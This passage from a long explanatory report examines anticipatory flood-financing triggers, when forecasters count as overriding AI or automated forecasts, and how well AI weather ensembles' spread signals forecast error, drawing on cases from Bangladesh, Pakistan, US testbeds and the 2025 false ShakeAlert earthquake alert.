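According to the Financial Protection Forum's slides, the second stage in 2025 required a forecast from Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre, one to five days ahead, of a river level more than 0.85 metres above the danger mark. GloFAS provided early notice and a probability, but whether the main spending began depended on the national centre's single forecast.

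The UN framework and the Bangladesh Red Crescent's own protocol were both in place when this river flooded in July 2024. South Asia Times' *Early Warning* reported that CERF allocated $6.2 million on 4 July, within 16 minutes of the flood alerts. According to ReliefWeb, this was four days before the flood. The programme reached 478,140 people, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025).

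The Red Crescent followed five days later. Its activation committee met at 10 a.m. on 9 July, looked at the GloFAS forecast and agreed that the conditions for the first trigger were "sufficiently met" (IFRC, *Bangladesh*, 2024). A later IFRC timeline (2024) dates the floods in the north to 3–8 July and puts the number of people affected at 5.1 million. If those dates are right, a protocol designed for a 15-day lead time started after the flooding had begun.

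The forecast never reached the Red Crescent's second trigger. The IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Operations Update #1* (2026) shows that CHF 248,188 of the CHF 259,432 budget, about 96 percent, stayed unspent. The society assisted 28,948 people instead of the planned 50,000.

The two-stage design worked as a financial control, because it held back the main budget when the condition for releasing it was not met. It is harder to call that a success for people along the river. The UN had released millions under its playbook for the same flood, so at least one of the two sets of thresholds was badly matched to it.

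### The case for binding triggers and the case for discretion

Supporters' first argument for binding triggers is speed. The 16-minute allocation in Bangladesh would have been impossible if officials had first had to agree that the flood was serious. But allocated money still has to reach people. In Djibouti, the IFRC's money arrived seven days after the society announced the activation, and the society had to begin with its own funds. In Bangladesh, agencies had registered 500,000 households in advance and could pay them by mobile phone. Much of the speed that people credit to binding triggers comes from this kind of preparation.

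A binding trigger also prevents bargaining while the river rises. Without one, a finance ministry can ask for one more forecast, and each district can argue that it should come first. Critics can fairly reply that the bargaining only happens earlier. In the IFRC's review, even simplified protocols, which are shorter and meant to be easier to write, took an average of 205 days from submission to approval. Still, these arguments do less harm in the dry season, when they delay a document rather than an evacuation.

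PrepareCenter's *Section 5*, a Red Cross guide to writing these plans, lists accountability among the benefits of a validated protocol, along with speed and coordination. Anyone can later compare the forecast with the threshold and see whether the agency acted as agreed. That check is weaker when a committee may decide that conditions were "sufficiently" met. A fixed threshold can also give officials an excuse for doing nothing if the forecast stayed just below it.

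The case for discretion rests partly on local knowledge. The town of Numan, also in Adamawa State, has a small flood plan with a budget of about €173,000. Its trigger requires a river level above 4 metres at the Numan gauge and news that one of two upstream dams is opening. According to Welthungerhilfe's *Anticipatory Action Plan (AAP) for Riverine Flood* (2025), water from the Kiri dam reaches the village of Luran before it reaches that gauge, and Luran lies lower. Villagers there, who already watch the river for foam and floating leaves, might see the flood before the trigger fires.

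Planners can write such knowledge into the trigger beforehand. In Numan, they adjusted the thresholds after meetings with residents, and the condition about the dams covers something a river gauge can't show in time. But this works only for dangers someone has thought of. If a road to the shelter washes out the day before the flood, a person there has to change the plan.

Forecast faults are another reason for experts to want the final say. An error like AICON's false coastal rain, for example, shouldn't release relief money. In Nepal, the designers addressed this risk by requiring a second source. The trigger needs both the 70 percent GloFAS forecast and an alert from the national hydrology and meteorology department, so a fault in GloFAS can't release the money alone. If GloFAS misses a flood, a river level above the danger mark can replace its forecast. The department's alert is still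 required, so the money would not be released if the department mistakenly failed to issue one.

Niger's framework avoids forecast faults because its trigger is a measured river level. WFP (2025) reported that the agencies acted after the river at Niamey reached 584 cm on 11 August 2025, above the 580 cm benchmark. The drawback is a shorter lead time, since flooding was imminent by then.

On balance, the case for binding triggers is stronger for releasing money than for deciding how to use it. An unnecessary payment of $135 does limited harm, but a delay can make the same payment useless. Moving a frail person unnecessarily can do more harm. A playbook could release the cash automatically and still leave the decision to evacuate a care home to someone who knows the residents and the road.

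### Acting without the trigger, and holding back

In 2025, Pakistan's Red Crescent had a simplified flood protocol for the Kabul River basin and had nearly finished a full protocol covering other rivers. On 29 and 31 August, forecasts met the full protocol's triggers on stretches of the Chenab and the Indus. It had technical approval but was still awaiting the IFRC's final approval, so the IFRC's fund could not pay. The German Red Cross and the German foreign ministry paid for the early actions instead.

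Severe floods hit the area of the older protocol in September but never met its threshold. Cloudbursts and flash floods caused much of the damage, in places the plan did not cover. The society followed its rule and did not activate the plan. A forecaster with full discretion might have recognised the danger, but the society had prepared for a river flood in other districts, so its supplies and volunteers may not have been in the right place.

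Agencies have also acted before their protocols were final or their preparations complete. In April 2026 several organisations in north-eastern Bangladesh, including the charities BRAC and World Vision, acted on a trigger in the final draft of a national protocol for flash floods. WFP (2026) noted that by then the river at Moulvibazar had already passed its pre-monsoon danger level and crop fields were under water. The actions came too late for those fields, though they were still early for any later, higher flood. The Anticipation Hub's *Zambia's Early Action Protocols in practice* describes how the Red Cross in Zambia activated only part of its flood protocol because it had not completed the necessary preparations. The Netherlands Red Cross paid for that part.

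None of these cases shows an agency refusing to act after a forecast had met an approved trigger. Such refusals may be rare, or agencies may not publish them, because they usually write reports only about activations. The IFRC's review covers five activations, and the hazard arrived in only three. In two of those three, the activation came much closer to the event than planned. If people never override a trigger, they will sometimes act when no hazard arrives, but these few cases can't show whether human judgement would have done better.

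The rules are unclear on whether a society may activate its protocol when the forecast has not met the formal trigger, who may decide this and what information they need. The review recommends that the IFRC clarify these points. Until it does, a society that expects a flood when the forecast is below the threshold has to request an exception in the short time before it arrives.

### What a signature binds when the model changes

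A signature on a playbook mainly commits a fund to pay when an agreed trigger is met. Signing can be less formal than it sounds. The partners in Numan planned a "formal symbolic endorsement" in an online meeting, where each would publicly repeat its commitment. The last signature can still decide whether the fund pays. In Pakistan, the trigger worked, but the IFRC's fund released nothing because that signature was missing.

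The agreed number comes from a model, and the people who run that model can change how it works after everyone has signed. Google runs the AI model behind Flood Hub, but WFP does not list Google among those who endorsed the Nigerian framework. GloFAS depends on ECMWF's weather forecasts, so an upgrade to those forecasts, such as the one in May 2026, can change GloFAS's river forecasts even if the river model stays the same.

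Suppose that, in the old version of a model, a river exceeds 3,000 cubic metres per second in one year out of five (all figures here are invented). The new version produces flows about 10 percent higher for the same past years, so the river exceeds 3,000 in one year out of three, and the 1-in-5-year flow is 3,300. If the trigger in the playbook stays at 3,000, the agency will pay out more often and for smaller floods, although the river has not changed. If the trigger is defined as "the 1-in-5-year flow", the threshold rises to 3,300, but only after someone has run the new version over the past years and recalculated the figure.

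After a model update, the agency can keep the same cost-loss ratio. If acting still costs 20 and the avoidable loss is still 100, it should still act above a 20 percent chance. But it has to check whether 14 of 50 ensemble members still mean a 28 percent chance. An update is more likely to affect a threshold such as Nepal's 70 percent, because the designers based it on how earlier forecasts had performed. They would need to repeat that test with the new version.

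Renegotiating agreed triggers and actions takes time. After the 2024 flood, the Bangladesh Red Crescent began revising its 2021 protocol and extending it to a second river. By June 2026 the revision was still unfinished, partly because the thresholds needed aligning and the national agencies had to agree on them. The society therefore asked to keep the existing protocol in force until 31 October 2026, with its actions unchanged. OCHA updated its Bangladesh framework in 2025 and listed improved forecasting models among the changes, but the summary of OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) does not state whether the thresholds also changed.

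A playbook could prepare for updates by naming the model version it relies on, requiring notice before a change and assigning someone to rerun past floods on the new version. It would also need an interim rule for changes during the flood season, such as keeping the old version running or relying on the national forecast alone. A change is already planned in Burkina Faso, where, according to Katch, OCHA built a monitoring system from other forecasts for the country's flood plan to use until a national model is ready. When that model arrives, the agencies will have to find out which of its forecasts correspond to the floods they agreed to act on.

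## What counts as an override

When partners write a trigger into a playbook before a flood, departures from it are easy to spot. A duty forecaster choosing between several models often has no preset trigger, so it may be unclear whether she has overridden anything.

A forecaster overrides a forecast or warning when the agency would have issued it had she done nothing, and she issues something different. This test settles most cases. If nothing would have gone out until she wrote it, she used her judgement but had nothing to override. An override also needs a record, because without one nobody can later compare her decision with the forecast it replaced.

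### Five decisions in the river town

Whether a forecaster has overridden an AI forecast depends on which forecast is the default. Suppose the AI model's rain forecast implies a peak of 5.4 metres at a town gauge, the physics-based model's implies 4.6, and the forecaster picks 4.6. If the flood service's manual says that the AI figure goes out unless someone changes it, she has overridden it by 0.8 metres. If the manual makes the physics-based figure the default, she has followed it. If the manual names neither, she has chosen between two pieces of guidance, and calling that an override would be arbitrary.

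The service has to name the default forecast before the event, because afterwards it could pick whichever one suited it. For example, managers could blame the forecaster for overruling the AI model if the river peaked at 5.3 metres, or credit the service for following the physics-based model if it peaked at 4.5. The service also has to specify exactly which forecast it means, because "the AI model" could refer to the single forecast or the ensemble average, from this morning's run or last night's, and these may differ by more than the forecaster's change.

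Now suppose the default is a plain average of the two models, 5.0 metres. The forecaster trusts the AI model less and cuts its weight to a quarter, which gives 4.8. She could also leave the weights alone and type 4.8 over the average. Both are overrides of 0.2 metres, and nobody reading the published forecast could tell which one she used. By evening, new runs give 6.0 from the AI model and 4.6 from the other. The plain average is now 5.3, but her weights give 4.95, just below the top of the embankment. The typed 4.8 stays or disappears depending on how the software handles manual edits when a new run arrives. Either kind of override can outlast the reason for it, so each needs an expiry time.

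Whether a veto counts as an override depends on how the service has set up its software. If a warning goes out automatically once the chance of a flood passes a threshold, a forecaster who stops it has overridden it. If the software only recommends the warning and waits for approval, she can get the same result by ignoring the message, which is not literally an override because she took no action. The service can count these cases too by treating the recommendation as the default and requiring her to accept or reject it.

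American forecast offices may soon face this problem. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype "warning recommender" that uses machine-learned storm probabilities to suggest areas for severe thunderstorm warnings. It could show storms above a default threshold of 40 to 60 percent, which each forecaster could adjust with a slider. A forecaster who set her slider to 75 percent would get no recommendation for a storm at 65 percent, so she would have nothing to reject. To count overrides properly, the office would have to compare her warnings with the recommendations at its standard threshold rather than at hers.

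A forecaster may also issue a warning that no model supports. For example, all the runs may show a harmless 4.0 metres, but a bridge keeper phones to report that fallen trees have jammed against the piers and water is backing up behind them. The forecaster's warning counts as an override because it would not go out without her. An agency can easily lose track of such overrides if its software records only changes to model output.

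### Procedures with and without a default

Vietnam's national forecasting centre follows the same eight steps in ordinary and hazardous weather, according to VietNamNet. Staff collect and process data, analyse current conditions, develop forecast and warning scenarios, discuss them, compile the bulletin, send it out, update it and evaluate its quality. They use AI as a "digital assistant" that takes over repetitive work and reduces technical errors. Nguyen Van Huong, the head of weather forecasting, says forecasters question the output, check it against observations and select the most appropriate scenario, rather than relying mechanically on any single model.

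Forecasters therefore make their main choice before a bulletin exists. VietNamNet mentions no default model or blend that would supply the bulletin if they made no choice, so selecting a physics-based scenario over an AI one would not be an override. Forecasters can have full control under such a procedure, but nobody could count how often they overruled the AI. Once issued, the bulletin becomes the default, because it stays in force unless they update it. An update therefore departs from the centre's own earlier forecast, not a model's.

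The Weather Company, a private American forecaster, adopted the opposite arrangement in July 2014. Its meteorologists had been editing forecasts before publication, which delayed publication by at least two hours. *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)*, by Rose, Eck and colleagues, reports that the new system gave meteorologists no time to review forecasts. Customers received a blend of models without interruption, while forecasters drew areas on a map and attached instructions to them. Some instructions set limits on the hourly forecast. Others added wording such as "scattered frost", described unusual local conditions or changed the weights in the rain blend. The software applied the instructions only when a customer requested a forecast.

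The blend went out by default if forecasters did nothing. But an area drawn by a forecaster did not always override it. Suppose a forecaster had drawn an area with a minimum rain chance of 60 percent. If the blend gave 40 percent there, customers saw 60. If the next run gave 70, they saw 70, and the minimum was still on the map but had no effect.

In a June 2015 survey, the company's forecasters liked the speed. One said that the time needed to prepare the first 60 hours of the forecast for a third of the country had dropped from up to two hours to about 30 minutes. But the forecasters also had trouble seeing what they were supposed to correct. One said that a new model run could change the forecast 20 to 30 minutes before the effect was visible on a map, and that customers could receive the changed forecast in the meantime. Another complained that the company discouraged or forbade many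 corrections because they spoiled its weather graphics, even though the corrections usually made the forecast much better. These are individual comments about a commercial product, not official warnings.

### Taking over storm forecasts and handing them back

Researchers tried a more flexible arrangement at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma, where forecasters test new tools on live and replayed storms. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) reports on three weeks of trials each year from 2014 to 2017. Thirty forecasters took part, including three who returned in 2017. Twenty-seven emergency managers joined from 2015 onward and used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens.

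The software represented each storm hazard as an object on a map, with an outline, a speed and direction, and a probability of severe weather. Forecasters could work at four levels of automation. They could create the whole forecast themselves, control the outline but leave some other part to the software, leave the outline to the software but change some other part, or leave everything automatic. An override could therefore be partial. It could also be temporary, because forecasters needed to switch levels as a storm strengthened or weakened.

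A drop in overrides can result from a change in the tools rather than from forecasters agreeing more with the model. In 2015, forecasters made about 60 percent of the forecasts entirely by hand, including most of those for tornadoes. In 2016, they left the outline to the software in more than 80 percent of the forecasts that allowed it, though the main storm model had changed little. Karstens and colleagues attribute the differences between years to the tools, which at first made it awkward to switch between levels of automation.

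When forecasters shared an object with the software, they changed the accompanying text and the expected course of the probability more than 80 percent of the time. They changed the speed and direction 40 to 50 percent of the time, and the outline only 10 to 20 percent. A single override rate would hide these differences. A forecaster who changes the direction probably thinks the software got it wrong, while one who rewrites the text may only be explaining the storm. All six emergency managers in the 2017 trials gave that text the highest score for importance.

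From 2016, every automated severe-storm object started as a lower-level message, and only a forecaster could raise it to a warning. About two-thirds of the messages forecasters issued in 2016 and 2017 were warnings. A forecaster who raised an automated object overrode the default but did not necessarily disagree with the model. The designers had chosen the default to keep the decision with a person, not because the lower level was the best guess. Counting these warnings as corrections of the model would make it look far worse than it was.

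Forecasters also need a way to hand control back. James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters’ Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, studied the nine forecasters in the 2016 trials. Average workload was moderate, a little under 50 on a 100-point scale. But once forecasters took over part of an object, they had to maintain that part for as long as the object lasted, and they said they could comfortably manage only four or five objects at a time. This made them hesitate to take over, so the developers added a "return to automation" function the following year.

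The software could also undo an override without notice. When storms merged, it sometimes replaced an object that a forecaster had edited, and she might not find out until she returned to that part of the map. During the second week, the researchers changed the display to show each proposed merger or split in blue, and the forecaster could accept or block it.

Overriding a forecast doesn't always improve it. *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* (Harrison, Karstens and McGovern, 2017), a preliminary analysis of the trials from 2014 to 2016, found that forecasters had difficulty understanding the reasoning behind the automated guidance. In many instances they adjusted it frequently, and sometimes they made it worse.

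### Who may override, and who has to agree

The duty forecaster is often the first to notice a wrong forecast, which is a good reason to let her change it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), such a person needs authority, skill, willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. The paper separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers retrain or redesign the system. A flood service could divide authority the same way. The duty forecaster could change tonight's forecast peak level on her own, but she would need approval from the people who maintain the forecast blend to change it for every town in the country.

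Requiring a second person to approve a forecaster's change can catch mistakes, but it takes time. In the 2016 testbed, forecasters needed about five minutes on average to update a tornado object, so a two-minute review would have added 40 percent. A review can also make the forecaster less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Suppose a forecaster working alone makes 10 wrong changes in a season, and a reviewer would catch half of them, letting five through. If she makes 20 because she expects someone else to check, 10 get through, as many as with no reviewer. The reviewer is more useful if he looks at the evidence before he hears her decision.

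Raising and lowering an alert can require different approval. In the river town, a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, so the service could let one forecaster raise an alert above the default immediately but require two to lower it. This is a proposal, not a rule from an agency's manual.

In testbed trials from 2021 to 2024, American forecasters typically issued tornado warnings at probabilities of 25 to 60 percent and severe thunderstorm warnings at 40 to 75 percent. Calhoun and colleagues think the tornado figures are lower probably because forecasters are less willing to miss a tornado. Forecasters who used the automated guidance in their own offices also preferred it to overpredict rather than underpredict. One wanted it "a little hot", but not so hot that people would discard it. Forecasters could ignore the extra storms it predicted, though, while the public receives every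 warning they issue.

During a night of tornadoes in North Dakota in June 2025, the automated tornado guidance detected 53 percent of the tornadoes with a threshold of 90 percent, and 33 percent of its alerts were false. With a threshold of 80 percent, it detected 85 percent, but 55 percent of its alerts were false. If each detected tornado corresponds to one correct alert, the lower threshold would detect 32 more out of every 100 tornadoes and add about 78 false alarms, or between two and three for each extra tornado detected. Many people would accept that for a tornado, but the figures come from a single event with the kind of storms that the guidance handles best.

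Letting any one person raise an alert adds false alarms. If three forecasters are on duty, and each would wrongly raise an alert on 2 percent of quiet days, independently of the others, the service would raise one on almost 6 percent of those days. That may be acceptable when an alert only puts rescue crews on standby. It is harder to justify when an alert leads to the needless evacuation of a care home, and a second opinion may then be worth the delay, both for raising an alert and for cancelling one.

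### Alerts too fast for review

Earthquake alerts leave no time for a person to approve them before they go out. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, uses seismometers to detect an earthquake and warn people before strong shaking reaches them. The most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km per second, so they reach a town 35 km away in about 10 seconds. If detection takes five seconds and a reviewer needs five more, the alert reaches the town just as the strong shaking does.

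At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. No such earthquake had happened. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, received instructions on their phones to drop, cover and hold on, according to a Reuters report in Aletihad. Robert de Groot, who leads the ShakeAlert operations team, told KQED that the system had never delivered an entirely false alert before.

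USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) preliminarily attributes the false alert to readings from five stations that the software wrongly combined into one earthquake. Three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals did not stop the alert.

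This false alert came from automated software meant to detect earthquakes that had already begun, not from an AI forecast. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still includes the event, with The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) among its reports. An AI system that had to send alerts within seconds would face the same limit on human review, however good its model was.

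The false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada went out automatically, before anyone had time to override it, and USGS could only cancel it afterwards. Reports differ on how long the cancellation took. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, gives several minutes, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* gives roughly an hour.

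As with India's monsoon messages, people have to exercise their authority beforehand, in this case by deciding how many stations must detect an earthquake and how strong the expected shaking must be before phones sound an alarm. Requiring a sixth station might have stopped the December alert, but it would also have delayed alerts for real earthquakes. USGS plans to change how the software identifies false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast. The rule could also vary with distance. The waves would have taken more than 80 seconds to reach the Bay Area, so the software could have waited for stations along the way to register shaking before alerting people there.

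Maintenance also affects how well these controls work. According to press coverage posted by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, California's governor linked the false alert to federal funding cuts and layoffs, while the Interior Department, USGS's parent agency, called the cause "purely technical". The USGS explanation identifies the communications fault but not its cause, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

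Operators can also shut the system down. Doing so after a false alert would prevent another, but people in California, Oregon and Washington would get no warning if a real earthquake struck. The agency therefore needs to decide in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown and who on the night shift may order one without waiting for a director's approval.

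## Ensemble spread as a sign of doubt

Ensemble spread comes with the forecast itself, so it is the earliest sign of doubt for a forecaster who is considering an override. When the members of an ensemble differ widely, small differences at the start have grown into large ones, and the members' average deserves less trust. An agency could, for example, require a second person to check any forecast whose spread exceeds a set value. This rule helps only if wide spread goes with large errors, which the agency has to test for each model.

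### What the spread should equal

Ensemble spread is the standard deviation of the members around their mean. For M members x₁ to x_M with mean x̄, the spread s is

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (M − 1) ]

Suppose five members forecast peaks of 4.3, 4.5, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.3 metres for the river town. The mean is 4.8 metres, and the forecasts differ from it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 metres. The squares of these differences add up to 0.64. Dividing by four gives 0.16, and the square root is 0.40, so the spread is 40 cm.

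An ensemble is reliable if the real outcome behaves like one more member. In that case the members and the actual peak are all draws from one distribution, with a centre μ and a variance σ². The actual peak misses the centre by some amount, and the average square of that miss is σ². The ensemble mean also misses the centre, because it averages only M draws, and the average square of its miss is σ²/M. If the draws are independent, the two add up:

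average squared error of the ensemble mean = σ² + σ²/M = σ² × (M + 1)/M

Over many forecasts, the average of s² equals the average of σ². The mean squared error should therefore equal the average ensemble variance times (M + 1)/M. With five members the factor is 1.2, so a spread of 40 cm should correspond to a root-mean-square error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 44 cm. With the 51 members of ECMWF's AI ensemble the factor is 1.02, so the correction hardly matters.

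Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, point out that the formula doesn't need full independence. It also holds if swapping the outcome with any member would leave the statistics unchanged. When a service measures the outcome with an imperfect gauge, it should first subtract the variance of the gauge's error from the mean squared error.

The formula describes averages, and single forecasts vary widely around them even when the forecasts are perfectly reliable, as *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) points out. If errors follow a bell curve and the spread is a reliable 40 cm, about one forecast in five will land within 10 cm of the truth, and about one in twenty will miss by more than 80 cm. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, concluded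 that spread is likely to be most useful when it is unusually large or unusually small for the place and season. An ordinary value adds little to what the forecaster already knows from the average error.

### When the spread is too small

Suppose the flood service looks up its past forecasts with a spread of about 40 cm and finds that their root-mean-square error was 60 cm. The ensemble is overconfident. If the service can tolerate errors of up to 50 cm, it might question any forecast with a spread above 50 cm. That rule would accept a forecast with a 40 cm spread, even though its typical error is 60 cm. If errors are one and a half times the spread throughout the range, the service would need a threshold of about 33 cm to catch forecasts with typical errors above 50 cm.

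Overconfidence causes the largest relative errors in the chances of rare water levels. If the forecast mean is 4.8 metres and errors are normally distributed, the chance that the water passes the 5.0-metre embankment is 31 percent with a true standard deviation of 40 cm and 37 percent with 60 cm. For a pumping station that floods at 5.8 metres, the chance rises from 0.6 percent to almost 5 percent.

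Widening the spread may be the wrong correction, though. Forecasts that are 45 cm too low on average, with a scatter of 40 cm around that, also have a root-mean-square error of 60 cm. Dirkson and Buehner warn that such a steady bias looks like too little spread. In that case, the service should add 45 cm to the forecast, which raises the chance of water going over the embankment to about 73 percent, compared with 37 percent if it widens the spread instead.

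An ensemble can also pass the test while consistently forecasting flood peaks too low. Suppose a river peaks near 5.0 metres in wet spells and 3.0 metres in dry ones, with a scatter of 30 cm around each. The ensemble's mean forecast is 4.6 metres in wet spells and 3.4 metres in dry ones. The 40 cm bias and the 30 cm scatter combine to give a root-mean-square error of 50 cm. If the ensemble's spread is also 50 cm, it matches the error, even though the forecast is on average 40 cm too low in wet spells. A check for overall bias would miss this because the bias averages out to zero over the year.

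Dirkson and Buehner prove the general version of this and find it plausible in operational weather ensembles. When each member varies too little over the seasons, the truth consistently lies among the most extreme members whenever the forecast departs much from normal. This is especially worrying for models that under-predict extremes, as AICON does. A service should therefore compare spread and error separately for its floods, even if it has few of them.

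### Setting a threshold from past cases

A service can avoid most of this theory by setting its spread threshold from its own past forecasts. It decides what counts as a large error, sorts the forecasts by spread, tries a threshold and counts the results. In the invented record below, 40 of 200 forecasts had large errors, and the threshold flags 50 forecasts.

| | Large error | Small error | Total |
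|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The threshold flags 25 of the 40 bad forecasts (62.5 percent) and 25 of the 160 good ones (15.6 percent). The duty forecaster doesn't yet know whether a forecast is good or bad, so she needs to know how likely a large error is once the forecast has been flagged or left unflagged. The chance is 50 percent for a flagged forecast and 10 percent for an unflagged one, compared with the 20 percent she would have assumed without the rule.

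A lower threshold might flag 90 forecasts, 34 of them bad. It would catch nine more bad forecasts and wrongly flag 31 more good ones. That is worthwhile if overlooking a bad forecast does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as doubting a good one. The lower threshold is probably better if a flag only takes ten minutes of a colleague's time, but the higher one may be better if a flag takes the model out of use for the night.

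With only forty bad forecasts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 76 percent, and the range is wider if several of those forecasts were for the same flood. The service should also test the threshold on seasons it did not use to set it, because a threshold tends to look better on the cases used to choose it.

How well spread indicates doubt also depends on the number of ensemble members. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, generated 200,000 artificial forecasts that were perfectly reliable by design, and varied the ensemble from 11 to 250 members. In the small ensembles, wide spreads overstated the error and narrow spreads understated it. A spread calculated from 11 members is a rough estimate, so many of the widest and narrowest spreads are partly due to chance.

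A developer who saw this pattern might try to fix a model that wasn't faulty. A service that sets its threshold from past cases is safer, because those cases already include the effect. But it would have to reset the threshold if the ensemble grew from 11 members to 51.

### Lead time, storm strength and hazard

American hurricane forecasters have long had a tool that works this way. *Ensemble Tropical Cyclone Forecast Performance And Prediction of Ensemble Forecast Error* (Goerss and Sampson, 2019) describes how the NHC and the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center predict the error of a consensus aid, mainly from the average distance between the models' positions and their consensus. The developers fit a separate equation to past seasons for each lead time, consensus aid and ocean basin. Forecasters see a circle on the map that should contain the storm's actual position about 67 percent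 of the time.

In the 2017 Atlantic season, the forecast circles contained the storm 67 percent of the time at one, two and three days ahead, 75 percent at four days and 71 percent at five. Their radii ranged from 19 to 139 km for one-day forecasts and from 230 to 676 km for five-day forecasts. A fixed radius limit of 200 km would therefore have flagged every five-day forecast that season and none of the one-day forecasts.

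The predicted error also depends on the storm's strength. In one of the equations, fitted by Goerss and Sampson for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the predicted error in nautical miles is 0.547 times the spread, minus 0.438 times the storm's initial wind in knots, plus 86. For a spread of 100 nautical miles, this gives an error of 123 nautical miles for a weak storm of 40 knots and 97 for a hurricane of 100 knots.

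These equations explained only 11 to 22 percent of the variation in the error. The circles were about the right size over a season, but they gave little indication of how accurate the forecast for any one storm would be.

For a river, the threshold should also depend on how close the forecast is to the level at which flooding starts. If the top of a town's embankment is at 5.0 metres, a forecast peak of 3.0 metres with a spread of 40 cm is five spreads below it, and no one needs to be alerted. The same spread around a peak of 4.8 metres makes it unclear whether the town will flood. The harm from a mistake also differs between hazards, so a service might accept more false flags for a flash flood, which leaves no time for a second forecast, than for a slow rise on a large river.

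### How reliable the spread of AI ensembles is

ECMWF's AI ensemble has much too little spread in its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) compares it with the centre's physics-based ensemble. Beyond the first 12 hours, the AI ensemble under-predicted cyclone winds by 23 to 30 knots (about 43 to 56 km/h), and its spread in maximum wind was much smaller than its error. Spread and error were closer in the physics-based ensemble. A rule based on raw spread would have counted the AI members' agreement on a weak storm as a reason for confidence.

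Much of that gap is bias, which the paper links to the AI model's coarser grid, so widening the spread alone would leave the winds too low. The paper instead tests a hybrid that runs the physics-based ensemble but pulls the large-scale weather pattern towards the AI forecast. The hybrid's cyclone tracks were clearly better than those of the physics-based ensemble, its storms kept their strength, and its spread and error were still comparable. ECMWF replaced its AI ensemble with version 2 in May 2026, two months after the paper, so the size of the gap may have changed.

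The problem also occurs outside cyclone forecasts. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), an earlier paper on an ECMWF AI ensemble, found that the AI ensemble's spread matched its error less well than the physics-based ensemble's did for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which meteorologists use to follow large weather systems.

The way developers build an ensemble can change its spread while barely changing its average forecast. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes an ensemble built by making small random changes to the learned parameters of ECMWF's single AI forecast model. In a cyclone case from October 2024, varying the starting state as well widened the early range of tracks from 48 to 96 km and raised the spread in intensity from 1.1 to 1.9 hPa. A 70 km threshold for track range would have flagged only the ensemble with varied starting states, although the two average forecasts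 were almost the same.

*WeatherNext 3* (2026) compares Google DeepMind's new model with its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, by the ratio of ensemble spread to error, which should be 1. For cyclone positions, the new model's ratio was slightly worse at short lead times and slightly better at longer ones. A service that had fitted thresholds to WeatherNext 2 would need to refit them for the new model, even though the new model may be better in other ways.

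Hurricane forecasters already use the spread of a DeepMind ensemble to decide how far to trust it. Freedman reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that the model made National Hurricane Center forecasters unusually confident that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly, about three days before it hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm. The forecasters were right, but one success can't establish that the ensemble's confidence is generally justified. Testing that would require collecting every forecast in which the ensemble gave, say, an 80 percent chance of rapid strengthening and counting how often it happened.

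James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, told Freedman that AI models are "kind of a black box", which makes it hard for meteorologists to judge a single run. Forecasters therefore rely more on the spread across many runs than they do with a physics-based model, whose workings they can partly follow. It is then more important to know whether the spread matches the actual forecast error, and the results so far suggest that forecasters should be careful with it for the strongest storms.

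### Disagreement between models and jumps between runs

In the river town, the predicted peak was 5.4 metres using the AI model's rainfall forecast and 4.6 metres using the physics-based model's. Two models can disagree this much even when each one's own ensemble is narrow. If all the AI members lie between 5.3 and 5.5 metres and all the physics-based members between 4.5 and 4.7, at least one ensemble is overconfident, but forecasters couldn't tell that from either spread alone.

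Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because models share data and often make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, averaging n models would divide the typical error by the square root of n. Goerss and Sampson found that in the 2017 Atlantic hurricane season, averaging five physics-based models reduced the track error only as much as averaging 1.4 to 1.6 independent models would have.

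A jump is a change from one run of the same model to the next, as when the AI forecast for the town rose from 5.4 metres in the morning to 6.0 in the evening. Forecasters dislike jumps, and it is natural to distrust a model whose forecasts keep changing. *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that distrust is justified, using physics-based ensembles from ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the American weather service for the 2019 to 2021 hurricane seasons. It measured how far each forecast track shifted sideways between runs 12 hours apart.

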